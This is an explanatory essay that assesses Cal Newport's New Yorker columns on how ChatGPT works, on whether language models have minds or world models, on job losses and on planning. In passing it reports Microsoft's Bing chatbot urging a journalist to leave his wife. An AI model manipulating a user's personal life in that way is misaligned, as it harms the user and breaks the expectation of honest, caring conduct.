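# Cal Newport's New Yorker explainers on how ChatGPT works, 2023–2024

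## April 2023: how Newport explained ChatGPT

Cal Newport is an American computer scientist and author who explained how ChatGPT and similar chatbots work in New Yorker columns in 2023 and 2024. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Newport concluded from how this program works that it has no goals, cannot plan and is not a mind that anyone needs to fear. He gave the explanation first, in April 2023, and the rest of his case depends on it.

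Newport works in a field related to AI. Dartmouth Engineering's listing for *How Worried Should We Be About AI?*, a lecture he gave that July, describes him as an associate professor at Georgetown University who studies the theory of distributed systems, or groups of computers that work on a problem together. General readers know him better for *Deep Work* and *Digital Minimalism*, his books about attention and technology.

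### From delight to alarm

The first column, "What Kind of Mind Does ChatGPT Have?", came out on 13 April 2023. Newport covered the same material that day in *Ep. 244* of his podcast, starting with the five months of news that led up to it. At first people shared screenshots for fun. A software developer had asked ChatGPT for a biblical verse, in the style of the King James Bible, on how to remove a peanut butter sandwich from a VCR. Someone else had it write a *Seinfeld* scene in which Jerry has to learn bubble sort, a simple method for putting a list in order. Within a week or two the mood began to change. NBC News reported that ChatGPT had passed a Wharton professor's MBA exam, and *Time* wrote about a man who had used it to produce a children's book in a weekend. Then Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a long conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged him to leave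 his wife.

On 24 March, the historian Yuval Harari and the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, argued in a *New York Times* essay that a machine with a mastery of language could "hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization", as Mollman reported in *A.I. is ‘seizing the master key of civilization’* (2023). They asked world leaders to buy time. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for a halt of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March. The letter is dated 22 March, but Newport places it a few days after the essay. His order probably reflects when people heard of the letter, since Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*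 (2023).

In *My Thoughts on ChatGPT*, Newport attributed the rising concern partly to "a lack of a deep understanding" of the new chatbots. On the podcast, he said more bluntly that people treat the system as a black box, imagine what it might do, and then frighten themselves with the story.

The pause letter also used the phrase "black box", but for a different problem. It called for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models", which it said "not even their creators" could understand. Those creators knew the design, but they could not tell from the finished parameters, the billions of numbers set in training, why a model gives one answer and not another. Newport explains the design to a public that had never seen it. His explanation does much less to solve the engineers' problem, and he treats the two problems as one.

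### Guessing, matching and voting

Newport explains ChatGPT by building an imaginary program from five ideas. He covers neural networks only briefly, at the end, and calls them "kind of a red herring".

The first idea is word guessing. Given "the quick brown fox jumped", the program outputs one word, "over". When the sentence is fed back in with "over" added, the program outputs "the". Computer scientists call this autoregressive generation. ChatGPT receives a request followed by a marker for its end, then adds the reply one word at a time. The program doesn't change as the text gets longer.

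Nearly all of this is true of the real system. The unit is a token, which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and Newport gives the size of the vocabulary as about 50,000. At Dartmouth in July, before about 150 people, he compared ChatGPT to a near-sighted frog that looks only one lily pad ahead, according to Dartmouth's *Cal Newport ’04 Discusses Changes Ahead From AI* (2023). The frog is a fair picture of the output and a poor one of the input. At every hop the text so far, including the request, feeds into the next prediction, up to a limit of about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT. (Whether a system that emits one token at a time can still have a destination is a question Newport took up in March 2024.)

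The second idea is a way to choose the word. Suppose the program has a large collection of human writing, which Newport calls the source texts. It takes the most relevant words of the input, such as "fox jumped over", finds them in the collection and copies the word that follows.

One match is a weak basis for choosing the next word, so the third idea is a vote. Each occurrence of "fox jumped over" counts as a vote for the word that follows it. Similar phrases, such as "cat jumped over", count as weaker votes. Newport gave no figures for this step, and the ones below are illustrative.

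| Phrase in the source texts | Next word | Times found | Weight | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox jumped over | the | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| fox jumped over | a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat jumped over | a | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

"The" has 8 votes out of 10 and "a" has 2. The program divides each count by the total to get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, then uses them to pick the next word at random. "Apple" never follows any such phrase, so in Newport's scheme it has no chance of being picked.

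A real model calculates its probabilities differently. Its last step produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the standard softmax function raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum. Scores of 4.0 for "the", 2.6 for "a" and −3.0 for "apple" (again invented, and ignoring the rest of the vocabulary) give about 80 percent, 20 percent and 0.07 percent. Since *e* to any power is above zero, "apple" always has some probability. Real systems do pick the token at random, as with the die, although engineers can also set them to take the top token every time.

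Newport said these three ideas were already enough to produce believable prose. He cited a Python program of a couple of hundred lines that used *Frankenstein* as its source text and matched on the last four words. He thought the Gothic sentences it produced were very good. Such a program doesn't process the meaning of the text, and he took this as a sign that the intelligence in the output comes from the people who wrote the input.

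*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested how much of a real language model's behaviour can be reproduced by counting of almost exactly this kind. Nguyen's rules express Newport's votes as fractions, dividing the number of times a phrase precedes a given word by the number of times the phrase occurs. With the figures above, "fox jumped over" gives "the" a probability of 8/9. A rule may also ignore a word, or let any word stand in its place, so that the cat counts along with the fox and the probability of "the" drops to 8/11. Nguyen trained a model of 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and looked for the rule that came closest to each of its predictions. The rule's top choice matched the model's 79 percent of the time. On Wikipedia text, which covers a wider range of subjects, the figure was 68 percent.

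That is better than many computer scientists would have guessed for Newport's simplified account. But Nguyen picked the best rule for each case after seeing what the model had predicted, and he calls the result a description, not an explanation. Something inside the model in effect determines which context words matter in each case, and the counts don't show what that is. Even when chosen in hindsight, the rules missed the model's top choice in about a third of the Wikipedia cases.

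### Features and "rules"

Newport's fourth idea, feature detection, addresses that gap. He says a chatbot's text has to fit the request as well as be believable. Certain patterns in the input mark it as a request for instructions, about a VCR, involving a peanut butter sandwich. Each pattern belongs to what he calls a rule, and the rule changes the voting. Suppose the reply so far ends with "the first step is to", and the source texts include a repair manual with the words "the first step is to open the tape slot". Because the VCR rule applies, the manual's vote for "open" counts for more than a vote from a cookbook would. Several rules can apply at once. Rules for VCRs, sandwiches and the King James Bible together produce the verse that went viral.

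In a real model, the transformer, the layered neural-network design behind ChatGPT, does the work that Newport assigns to relevant words and rules. In GPT-3, each token enters as a list of 12,288 numbers, and the lists pass through 96 blocks in sequence. Each block has two main parts.

The first part is self-attention, which Newport mentions and then sets aside as too complicated. For each position in the text, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then mixes in information from them in proportion to those weights. At "over", it might give "jumped" and "fox" large weights and "quick" a very small one. The heavily weighted tokens correspond to Newport's relevant words, except that training sets the parameters behind the weights, the weights change with the text, and a block computes many sets of them in parallel. Nguyen calls attention "in essence a soft context-selection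 mechanism", which fits Newport's picture well.

After attention comes a feed-forward network, which contains the closest real counterpart to Newport's rules. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) describe such a layer as a large set of pairs, each made up of a key and a value. The key detects a pattern. Multiplying it with the incoming list of numbers measures how strongly the pattern is present, and a negative result counts as zero. That measure then scales the value, which raises the scores of some possible next tokens and lowers the scores of others. The layer adds up all the scaled values and passes on the sum.

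To test whether people could make sense of the patterns, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each key, they gave graduate students in language processing the 25 pieces of training text that activated it most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they were more often about meaning. One key responded to passages about television shows, which is similar to detecting *Seinfeld* scripts. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses the key-value picture, in a comparison with a newer method for finding readable features.

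The same experiments are also the best reason to distrust the word "rule". A typical input activated between 10 and 50 percent of the 4,096 pairs in a layer, so hundreds of them at once. In at least 68 percent of cases, the layer's top word was one that no single pair would have ranked first. The predictions of individual pairs were also often hard to interpret. Geva and colleagues checked how often a value's top-ranked token was the word that came next in the text that best triggered its key. This almost never happened in the lower layers, and in the upper ones the rate rose to 3.5 percent, which is thousands of times better than chance but still small. A transformer has a great many overlapping tendencies, most of which mean little until combined with the others, rather than one page of rules for VCRs and another for sandwiches.

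### Training on "to be or not to be"

Nobody could write that many rules by hand, so Newport's fifth idea is self-training. The rule books start out filled with nonsense. The program gets a piece of real text with the last word removed, such as "to be or not to", and outputs a wrong word, such as "dog". It compares that word with the original, "be", and adjusts every rule slightly to make the output a little less wrong. Newport says this process repeats hundreds of billions of times, on text that includes data from more than 12 years of web crawling. He cites an estimate that the work would take a single processor over 350 years.

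His simple description of the goal is accurate. OpenAI described GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, as "trained simply to predict the next word" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The nudge works differently from his version, however. The training program looks at the probability that the model gave to the correct token and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of that probability, without rolling a die to choose a word or marking "dog" wrong. Suppose the untrained model gives "be" a probability of 0.01 and "dog" 0.05 (again, illustrative figures). The penalty is −ln 0.01, or about 4.61. The program then uses calculus to find which direction of change in each parameter would reduce the penalty, and moves each one a tiny step that way. The upward push on the score for "be" is proportional to 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and the downward push on the score for "dog" is proportional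 to 0.05. If the probability of "be" rises to 0.011 after the step, the penalty falls to about 4.51. A real training run scores every position in the passage together, so the model also learns from predicting "or" after "to be".

This penalty connects the fifth idea to the third, because training to reduce it can produce the same result as an election without anyone counting votes. If "fox jumped over" comes before "the" eight times in nine, the average penalty for that phrase alone is lowest when the model gives "the" a probability of exactly 8/9. Nguyen's measurements showed that the more often a context appeared in the training text, the closer the model's predictions came to the frequencies counted in that text.

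Newport's five ideas leave out a step in how ChatGPT was made. He credits feature detection with making the program answer the question, but GPT-3 also detected features, and it would often respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. OpenAI turned it into a chatbot by training it further on sample answers that people had written and on people's ratings of its replies. Newport mentions this training later in the episode, in reply to a listener, but says he doesn't want to go into detail.

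### 1.5 million books

Newport's explanation relies heavily on scale. He says people find it hard to believe that rote rules could handle any request because they picture the couple of dozen rules they could write themselves, or perhaps the thousand a team could write over years. GPT-3's parameters, if written out, would fill over 1.5 million average-length books.

The estimate of 1.5 million books is reasonable. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, or about 117,000 per book, which is the length of a fairly long book if each number counts as a word. Counting characters instead, with eight for each number and its space and 600,000 per book, gives about 2.3 million books. The parameter count follows from GPT-3's design. By Geva and colleagues' formula, a block whose lists have length *d* has about 4*d*² parameters for attention and 8*d*² for the feed-forward network. GPT-3 has 96 blocks and a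 *d* of 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, about 116 billion of them in the feed-forward networks. Most of the parameters outside the blocks are in the vocabulary table.

The books would contain numbers, not rules, and nobody could open one to the page on VCRs. In his Dartmouth lecture, Newport moved further from the arithmetic. He described a whole university library "full of books just describing different patterns it might recognize", along with chains of logic, and still more books than the building could hold. That may be true in some loose sense, but the number of parameters doesn't show it.

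Newport had little choice but to use GPT-3's figures, although GPT-4 was already a month old. Contrary to custom, OpenAI had published no such details about GPT-4, as Akhil noted in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023).

Newport got the size of GPT-2 wrong. Asked on the podcast how much larger these models might get, he said off the cuff that GPT-2 had "17 billion or something like this" parameters and GPT-3 about ten times as many. OpenAI gives 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2, which makes GPT-3 about 117 times larger. He may have been thinking of Turing-NLG, a 2020 Microsoft model that did have 17 billion. He built on the tenfold figure, saying that the growth had made GPT-3 more flexible but not ten times better at any one task, and that the work ahead would be to make models smaller. A listener who relied on that figure would have badly underestimated how fast OpenAI's models were growing.

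### What the trained model no longer contains

On the podcast, Newport guessed that his fellow computer scientists were "probably yelling" at their headphones that a language model doesn't search its source texts and has no individual rules. He agreed with these objections ("It's all true") but said that the networks hold the strategy he had described, but in a "condensed, jumbled, mixed up manner". While writing the column, he had put the five ideas to experts on language models, who told him that this was more or less what happens.

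The concession is fair, and it applies more broadly than he says. When someone sends ChatGPT a request, the language model has only its parameters and the words in front of it, with no collection of texts to look through. The parameters don't have much room for the collection either. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on random data, which a model can only memorize, and found that models of the GPT type can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For GPT-3 that would be some 79 gigabytes. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4 bits, or 44 to 88 gigabytes for GPT-3. The web crawl in GPT-3's training text came to about 570 gigabytes after filtering. The comparison is rough, because text compresses well and the largest model that Morris and colleagues tested had 1.5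 billion parameters, but it gives no reason to think that the parameters hold the whole collection.

A bigger library would not have helped the *Frankenstein* program much anyway. By Dartmouth's account, Newport told his audience that the composure of advanced chatbots comes from scale and not from any new mechanism, but the program shows the problem with that explanation. It matches on four words. If it matched on ten tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about 10^47 possible contexts, so nearly every context it met would be new and it would find nothing to count. It could keep producing text by falling back on shorter phrases, but it would lose track of the request. A transformer can handle new contexts because it turns similar contexts into similar lists of numbers, so what it learns about one in training carries over to others. Newport's weaker votes for "cat jumped over"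 hint at this process, which a real model mostly relies on.

Morris and colleagues trained models on larger and larger sets of text and found that the models memorised until their capacity was full. Past that point, the models retained less of the particular texts and began to generalise, doing better on passages that were not in the training data.

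## April 2023: what he concluded about minds and jobs

Newport concluded from his explanation that ChatGPT is not a mind and that it will almost certainly not take your job. In a post on the day the column appeared, he called what OpenAI had released "more automaton than golem". A golem is a clay figure in Jewish legend that comes to life and, in some versions, runs out of control, whereas an automaton only carries out set motions.

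### From fixed parameters to no mind

Put together from the post and the podcast, his argument about minds runs like this:

1. Once training ends, the model's parameters stay the same, whatever anyone types.
2. So the model has no changing state, no memory and no sense of self that it updates. It has no incentives either.
3. It has no model of the things it writes about, and so no way to check whether an answer makes sense.
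4. Nothing can be conscious or self-aware without a memory that changes and an up-to-date model of itself and its surroundings.
5. Therefore ChatGPT is not conscious or self-aware, and no large language model ever will be.

Newport said, "Architecturally, it's impossible," in *Cal Newport's Thoughts on ChatGPT*, a podcast episode from the same day. He allowed that another kind of AI, one with incentives and a model of the world that it keeps updating, might eventually become self-aware.

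The requirement about memory is a claim about consciousness in general, so details about transformers can't establish it. Newport treats it as true by definition. He also moves from consciousness to safety, sometimes within a sentence. He said these programs could never approach self-awareness, consciousness "or something we would have to be concerned about". He makes at least three claims here, and each needs its own support.

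| Claim | What must be true of the program | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is not conscious | It has no changing state or memory | Consciousness requires them |
| ChatGPT does not understand what it writes | It has no internal model of its subject | Understanding requires one |
| ChatGPT is not dangerous | It has no incentives and cannot plan | Only a program with aims of its own can do harm |

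It's easy to see that the last assumption is false. Flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, and nobody supposes that the software was conscious or wanted anything. Several of Newport's readers made a related point under his post: an AI may have no motives, but the people using it do. One of them expected a flood of made-to-measure propaganda. So a proof that ChatGPT has no inner life would leave the question of danger about where it was. (Whether more recent models have something like goals is a matter for Newport's later case against fear of AI.)

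### A fixed network and a growing text

Newport is right that the parameters don't change during a conversation. He mentions that the text does change, but as if it hardly mattered. Each step adds a token to the text, and the text so far affects everything that comes after. If a user gives her name in the first message, the model can use it ten replies later.

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with this arrangement. It has a fixed table of rules and a tape on which it reads and writes symbols. With a long enough tape and the right table, it can carry out any computation that a modern computer can. The tape is its memory, even though the table never changes. GPT-3's equivalent of the tape was short and started blank in each new conversation.

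Engineers were already working around that limit. One reader commented under Newport's post that people were giving language models a "working memory" by summarising the conversation so far or by connecting the model to a searchable database. In February 2024, OpenAI began testing a memory feature for ChatGPT that saves facts about a user and adds them to the text the model receives in later conversations. It is therefore no longer accurate to say that ChatGPT has "no memory", although the underlying network is still "static".

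Newport kept to his position in *When it Comes to AI*, a post from late 2025. He wrote that the same unchanging network generates every word, with "no spontaneous or ongoing computation". A reader replied that software agents run such a network in a feedback loop, where each result becomes part of the next input. Such a loop is ongoing computation, at least while it runs.

None of this is evidence that ChatGPT is conscious, since a phone has a memory too. But "impossible" was a strong word, and it depended on both the missing memory and the idea that a conscious being must have lasting memory. Henry Molaison, an American who lost parts of both temporal lobes to surgery in 1953, could form almost no new lasting memories of events for the remaining 55 years of his life. He could still follow a conversation as it happened, and no one doubted that he was conscious. He could also learn some motor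 skills, so his brain was never static in the way that GPT-3 is, but it would be odd to say that those skills made him conscious.

### The sandwich in the VCR

A Yale student had written to the podcast that AI made it hard for him to concentrate on his studies. To reassure him, Newport returned to the biblical-style verse about the peanut butter sandwich. He said ChatGPT has no internal model of a VCR and a sandwich in which it tests strategies before explaining the one that works. It just puts more votes on "peanut butter", he said, because the request mentioned peanut butter.

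He used the same idea to explain the chatbot's mistakes. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had banned answers from ChatGPT because they sounded convincing but were often wrong. In Newport's view, a program that has no concept of sorting can't detect that its sorting code has a "less than" where it needs "less than or equal to". That may be so, but mistakes are weak evidence that a program lacks a concept, since a person with a rough idea of how a VCR works also gives bad advice about VCRs.

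In the sandwich example, Newport denies that the program has any internal picture of the situation and that it tests actions on that picture. Testing actions is planning, which he took up in March 2024. Next-word training doesn't require the program to form an internal picture, but it doesn't rule that out either. If keeping track of a situation helps to predict the next word, training may produce the machinery to do it.

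Li, Hopkins and colleagues had found a case of this six months before the column. Their paper, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), used the board game Othello, where they could say exactly what a correct internal picture would contain. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs that have been on the board since the start, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

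The team trained a small GPT-style model on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a sequence of tokens, one for each square played, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time in games that were not in its training data, compared with 93 percent for an untrained copy. Memorised games couldn't account for this. The team trained the model again without the quarter of all possible games that begin on one of the four opening squares, and the error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

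Next they looked for a representation of the board inside the model. For each square they trained a probe, a small separate network that takes the model's internal numbers and predicts whether the square is black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent on an untrained model.

A probe may detect information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also interfered with the model as it ran. They altered its internal numbers until the probe's output showed a changed square, such as a white disc in place of a black one. Then they let the model finish and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. It made an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. On positions that no legal game could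 reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59. This result should matter most to skeptical readers, because no training game could have contained those boards.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the exercise with seven language models and a different method, and concluded that all seven had learned the layout of the board. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) also defines a "world model" by whether a situation can be recovered from a model's internals and shown to affect its predictions.

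*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) offers evidence on the other side. The team trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it accurately predicted the paths of planets even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, its predictions implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for each slice of the data. The team also found that Othello models given a new task relied more on the set of legal next moves than on the board itself. A model may track only as much of the world as its predictions require.

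*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (Drożdż and Heilbron, 2026) tested models on short stories about objects in containers, which are closer to the sandwich example. In one, Lila puts a bookmark in a bag and then moves it to a drawer. The test was whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation with the bookmark in the right place. People working under time pressure chose correctly 79 percent of the time. A model with 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's size, matched them, and two models with about 70 billion made almost no mistakes. Replacing the objects with nonsense words such as "kel" and "gallel" changed accuracy by no more than three points, so the models weren't relying on learned associations such as keys often being in drawers.

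The test is easier than it looks, however. The last container mentioned in the last sentence that names the object is the right answer to all eleven sample questions that Drożdż and Heilbron print. They acknowledge that they can't tell from their results which method a model uses.

The Othello work shows that Newport couldn't infer from the way ChatGPT learns that it lacked an internal VCR, though none of these experiments shows that it had one in April 2023. He has since changed his view on this point. In his 2025 post, he separated two of the claims he had combined, agreeing with the writer James Somers that fixed networks can hold "an impressive amount of understanding" while still denying that they are conscious.

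### The e-mail to the dean's office

Newport based his forecast about jobs on his view that ChatGPT can write passable text on any mix of subjects in any mix of styles, as long as they appeared often enough in its training data. He argued that most office work isn't like that. On the day he finished the column, he and some colleagues had written an e-mail to the dean's office at Georgetown about a subtle point in the faculty-hiring process. It had to go to the right person, with careful wording about earlier conversations. Nothing in ChatGPT's training could have helped. He added that few employers would hand work to "an unrepentant fabulist". When a listener predicted mass job loss within five years, Newport gave the idea "big thumbs down".

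The e-mail is a weaker example than it seems because, although ChatGPT had never read about Georgetown's hiring process, Newport could have pasted the earlier messages into his request. On the same podcast, he said language models are good at reworking text someone gives them, such as a doctor's sloppy notes. One reader asked why a company couldn't train a chatbot on its own office correspondence.

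Other readers said they had already seen jobs disappear. The first commenter described a company that had just fired its entire four-person marketing department because the chief executive could get usable copy from ChatGPT in under an hour. Another reported knowing writers whose clients now wanted ten times the output or had stopped calling. These anecdotes are unverified. A more careful objection was that "taking your job" is the wrong test, because demand for copywriters can fall if each one gets much more done, even if no machine replaces any particular copywriter. Some readers sided with Newport, and one noted that nobody can fire or punish ChatGPT for a mistake, so a person has to remain responsible.

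Newport had made a version of the productivity argument himself, in a part of the episode that fits badly with his headline. He expected dull, specialised AI tools to take over scheduling, data gathering and most e-mail. Three people might then do the work of ten, and a company could either grow or "fire seven of those knowledge workers". He didn't think these tools would run on large language models, but companies now use such models to build agents for these chores.

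### Layoffs and missing hires

The forecast can be compared with later layoff figures. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs economists had counted 208,000 corporate layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026.

That is about 5,000 a month. The monthly numbers vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which keeps its own count, recorded 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Goldman sees the drag on employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, so the reader with the story about the marketing department may have been right, but early.

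*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a larger number, from a study by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit set up to help workers adapt to AI. RAISE US's partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, the month of Newport's column, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute this to workers "not being hired in the first place" rather than to layoffs.

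A young graduate can miss out on a job because of AI in this way, and Goldman's count would not include that loss.

Neither figure can show that AI was the cause. Goldman's count includes only cuts that companies attributed to AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It also relies on the companies' own explanations, and "AI" may sound better to investors than "we hired too many people". The missing 1.5 million is the difference between the actual number and a projection of the past trend. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could account for part of that gap. The timing also suggests other causes, since ChatGPT was five months old in April 2023 and few employers had reorganised anything around it.

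Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, tried to estimate AI's causal effect on wages and employment in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to divide 321 occupations into two groups, with heavier and lighter AI use, and compared how wages and employment changed in each after 2023. Real wage growth was 6.7 percent lower in the heavy-use occupations, but they found no detectable effect on employment. Their data end in 2025, and the method works only if the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which is doubtful after a hiring boom that favoured office and technology work.

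So far, Newport's forecast has held up better than his reason for it. Most people who had an office job in April 2023 have not lost it to a chatbot, though the five years he was asked about run until April 2028. Goldman expects AI to displace one worker in 11 eventually, and finds that companies have tended to wait for recessions to make such layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

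### Watching students write

Newport next tried to find out what ChatGPT was doing to people's work by watching them use it. The New Yorker published "What Kind of Writer Is ChatGPT?" on 3 October 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024). In *The Perfect Cheating Machine?*, a post about the column, Newport described a graduate student he called Chris, who was using ChatGPT on an important anthropology paper. Chris rarely kept the text ChatGPT produced, though many teachers had expected the chatbot to write their students' papers, and he didn't seem to be working any faster. Newport wouldn't have called this cheating, but if he had been Chris's professor, he would have wanted to know about it.

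The students he observed mostly talked with the chatbot about their writing. This took longer than just writing, but it spared them the most intense concentration, "rounding those spikes into the smooth curves of a sine wave". In *Is AI Making Us Lazy?*, Newport later found some support in an MIT Media Lab experiment that recorded brain activity during essay writing. People who wrote unaided showed stronger connectivity in one band of brain waves than people who used ChatGPT, and the researchers took this as a sign that the ChatGPT group had handed over some of the creative work. The result fits Newport's account, but it could also mean that people simply copied ChatGPT's text.

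Nobody would have predicted how Chris used ChatGPT from the five-step explanation. Newport drew a similar lesson and advised readers to spend less time on forecasts about the next model and more on watching what people do with the current one. His sample was small, however, and students who agree to let a professor watch them are probably not the ones who paste in a finished essay. A professor with 28 years at a regional university commented under the post that many of their students use AI "for EVERYTHING", including journal entries and e-mails, and mostly hand in the result unedited.

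## March 2024: whether a language model can plan

A year after his first column, Newport made a stronger claim in "Can an A.I. Make Plans?", arguing that no system built like GPT-4 will ever plan, however large it gets. He used "planning" to mean simulating the results of possible actions before choosing one. In a post about the column, he wrote that people do this all day. They imagine how different replies might change the mood of a serious conversation, and they predict how slowly each checkout line will move at the supermarket.

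Newport thought nearly all goal-directed behaviour requires simulating the future. A language model passes information through fixed layers in one direction, so he called it "incapable of recurrence or iteration or on-demand exploration of novel possibilities". It therefore can't simulate the future, which "true planning" requires. He didn't rule out a real HAL 9000, the computer in *2001* that refuses to open the pod bay doors, because other kinds of program can simulate the future and he expected engineers to connect them to language models.

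In December 2023, Willison (2023) quoted the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who also called planning the missing piece. Howard said language models "just fail terribly" at simple puzzles that require trying things and backtracking, unless their training data contained something similar.

### Changing a 4 to a 6

Newport's main example came from Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research, whose team had tested GPT-4. The team gave it the equation 7\*4 + 8\*8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 106. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer.

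The total has to go up by 14. Adding 1 to the 7 raises the total by 4, adding 1 to either 8 raises it by 8, and adding 1 to the 4 raises it by 7. Since 14 is a multiple of 7 but not of 4 or 8, the only whole-number solution is to change the 4 to a 6, which gives 42 + 64 = 106.

Newport says people find the answer by simulating what more 7s would do to the sum. Some people probably do, but the solution above is ordinary algebra and doesn't involve imagining any future. Both methods need intermediate results, such as the 14, that don't appear in the question, and a model that has to answer at once must work them out in a single pass. Bubeck himself gave a simpler explanation, that "the arithmetic is shaky." So the example is weak evidence about planning in particular.

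The poem is better evidence. Bubeck's team asked GPT-4 for a poem that made sense and whose last line was the first with its words in reverse order. GPT-4 started with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so it had to finish with "Crowd the across voice his heard I", which makes no sense. "Roads follow rivers" would have worked, because "Rivers follow roads" also makes sense, but a poet has to think of the last line before writing the first.

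### The reader's loop

A reader objected that Newport had described only how the model produces one token. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, the reader argued, "so there is, in fact, a loop." That is why a user can ask ChatGPT to plan an activity step by step and then carry out the plan. The reader added that GPT-4 could call outside functions, which might store its plans or delete its last few tokens when they led nowhere.

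In an invented example of how the loop could solve the arithmetic problem, the model writes: "Try 5 instead of 4. 7\*5 is 35, and 35 + 64 is 99. Too low. Try 6. 7\*6 is 42, and 42 + 64 is 106." Each pass only has to do a small piece of arithmetic because the earlier results are already in the text. The model has tried an action and used the result to choose a different one, which is what Newport meant by planning, even though the network is as static and feed-forward as he said. The poem is no harder to fix, since the model can draft both lines in its notes before it starts.

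Someone replied that "this would be terribly inefficient". The writer was quite possibly Newport, since the reply mentions conversations with "elite AI researchers" and repeats the column's conclusion. The writer said those researchers expected language models to handle language and planning engines to handle planning, with a control program connecting them. As evidence, the writer pointed out that OpenAI had hired Noam Brown to run a project called Q\*.

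But Newport had written in the column that a language model can't plan, and "inefficient" is a much weaker criticism. The reply includes no claim that the loop would fail.

### What written steps add

Five months before the column, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) had worked out how much the loop adds in theory. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* compares transformers that answer at once with transformers that first write intermediate tokens. Its formal definition of writing these steps is the reader's loop. How much the loop adds depends on how the number of steps grows with the length of the input, *n*.

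| Written steps | If *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can then do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of layers can handle |
| About log *n* | 10 | Barely more |
| About *n* | 1,000 | Imitate any machine that has a fixed set of states |
| About *n*² | 1,000,000 | Tell whether a route exists on a map of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of *n* | A billion for *n*³ | Solve every problem that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

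(The middle column ignores constant factors.)

The first row supports Newport. A single pass through the model uses the same number of layers whether a map has ten streets or ten million, but finding a route takes more sequential steps as the map grows. A bigger model can handle larger maps, but some maps will still be too large for it. This argument depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

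The other rows support the reader. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can imitate *t* steps of a Turing machine by writing *t* tokens. The tokens serve as a record of the machine's tape, and the transformer uses attention to look up the part it needs for the next step. With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey of this research.

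These theorems describe what a slightly idealised transformer could do with some setting of its parameters. They don't show that training will find that setting. They also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they can't explain why GPT-4 failed on a sum with four numbers.

### A rabbit at the end of the line

Some of the best evidence of how far ahead a single pass looks comes from experiments with rhyme. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that the model's internal numbers already represented "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break before the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had shaped the middle of the line as well as the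 end. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

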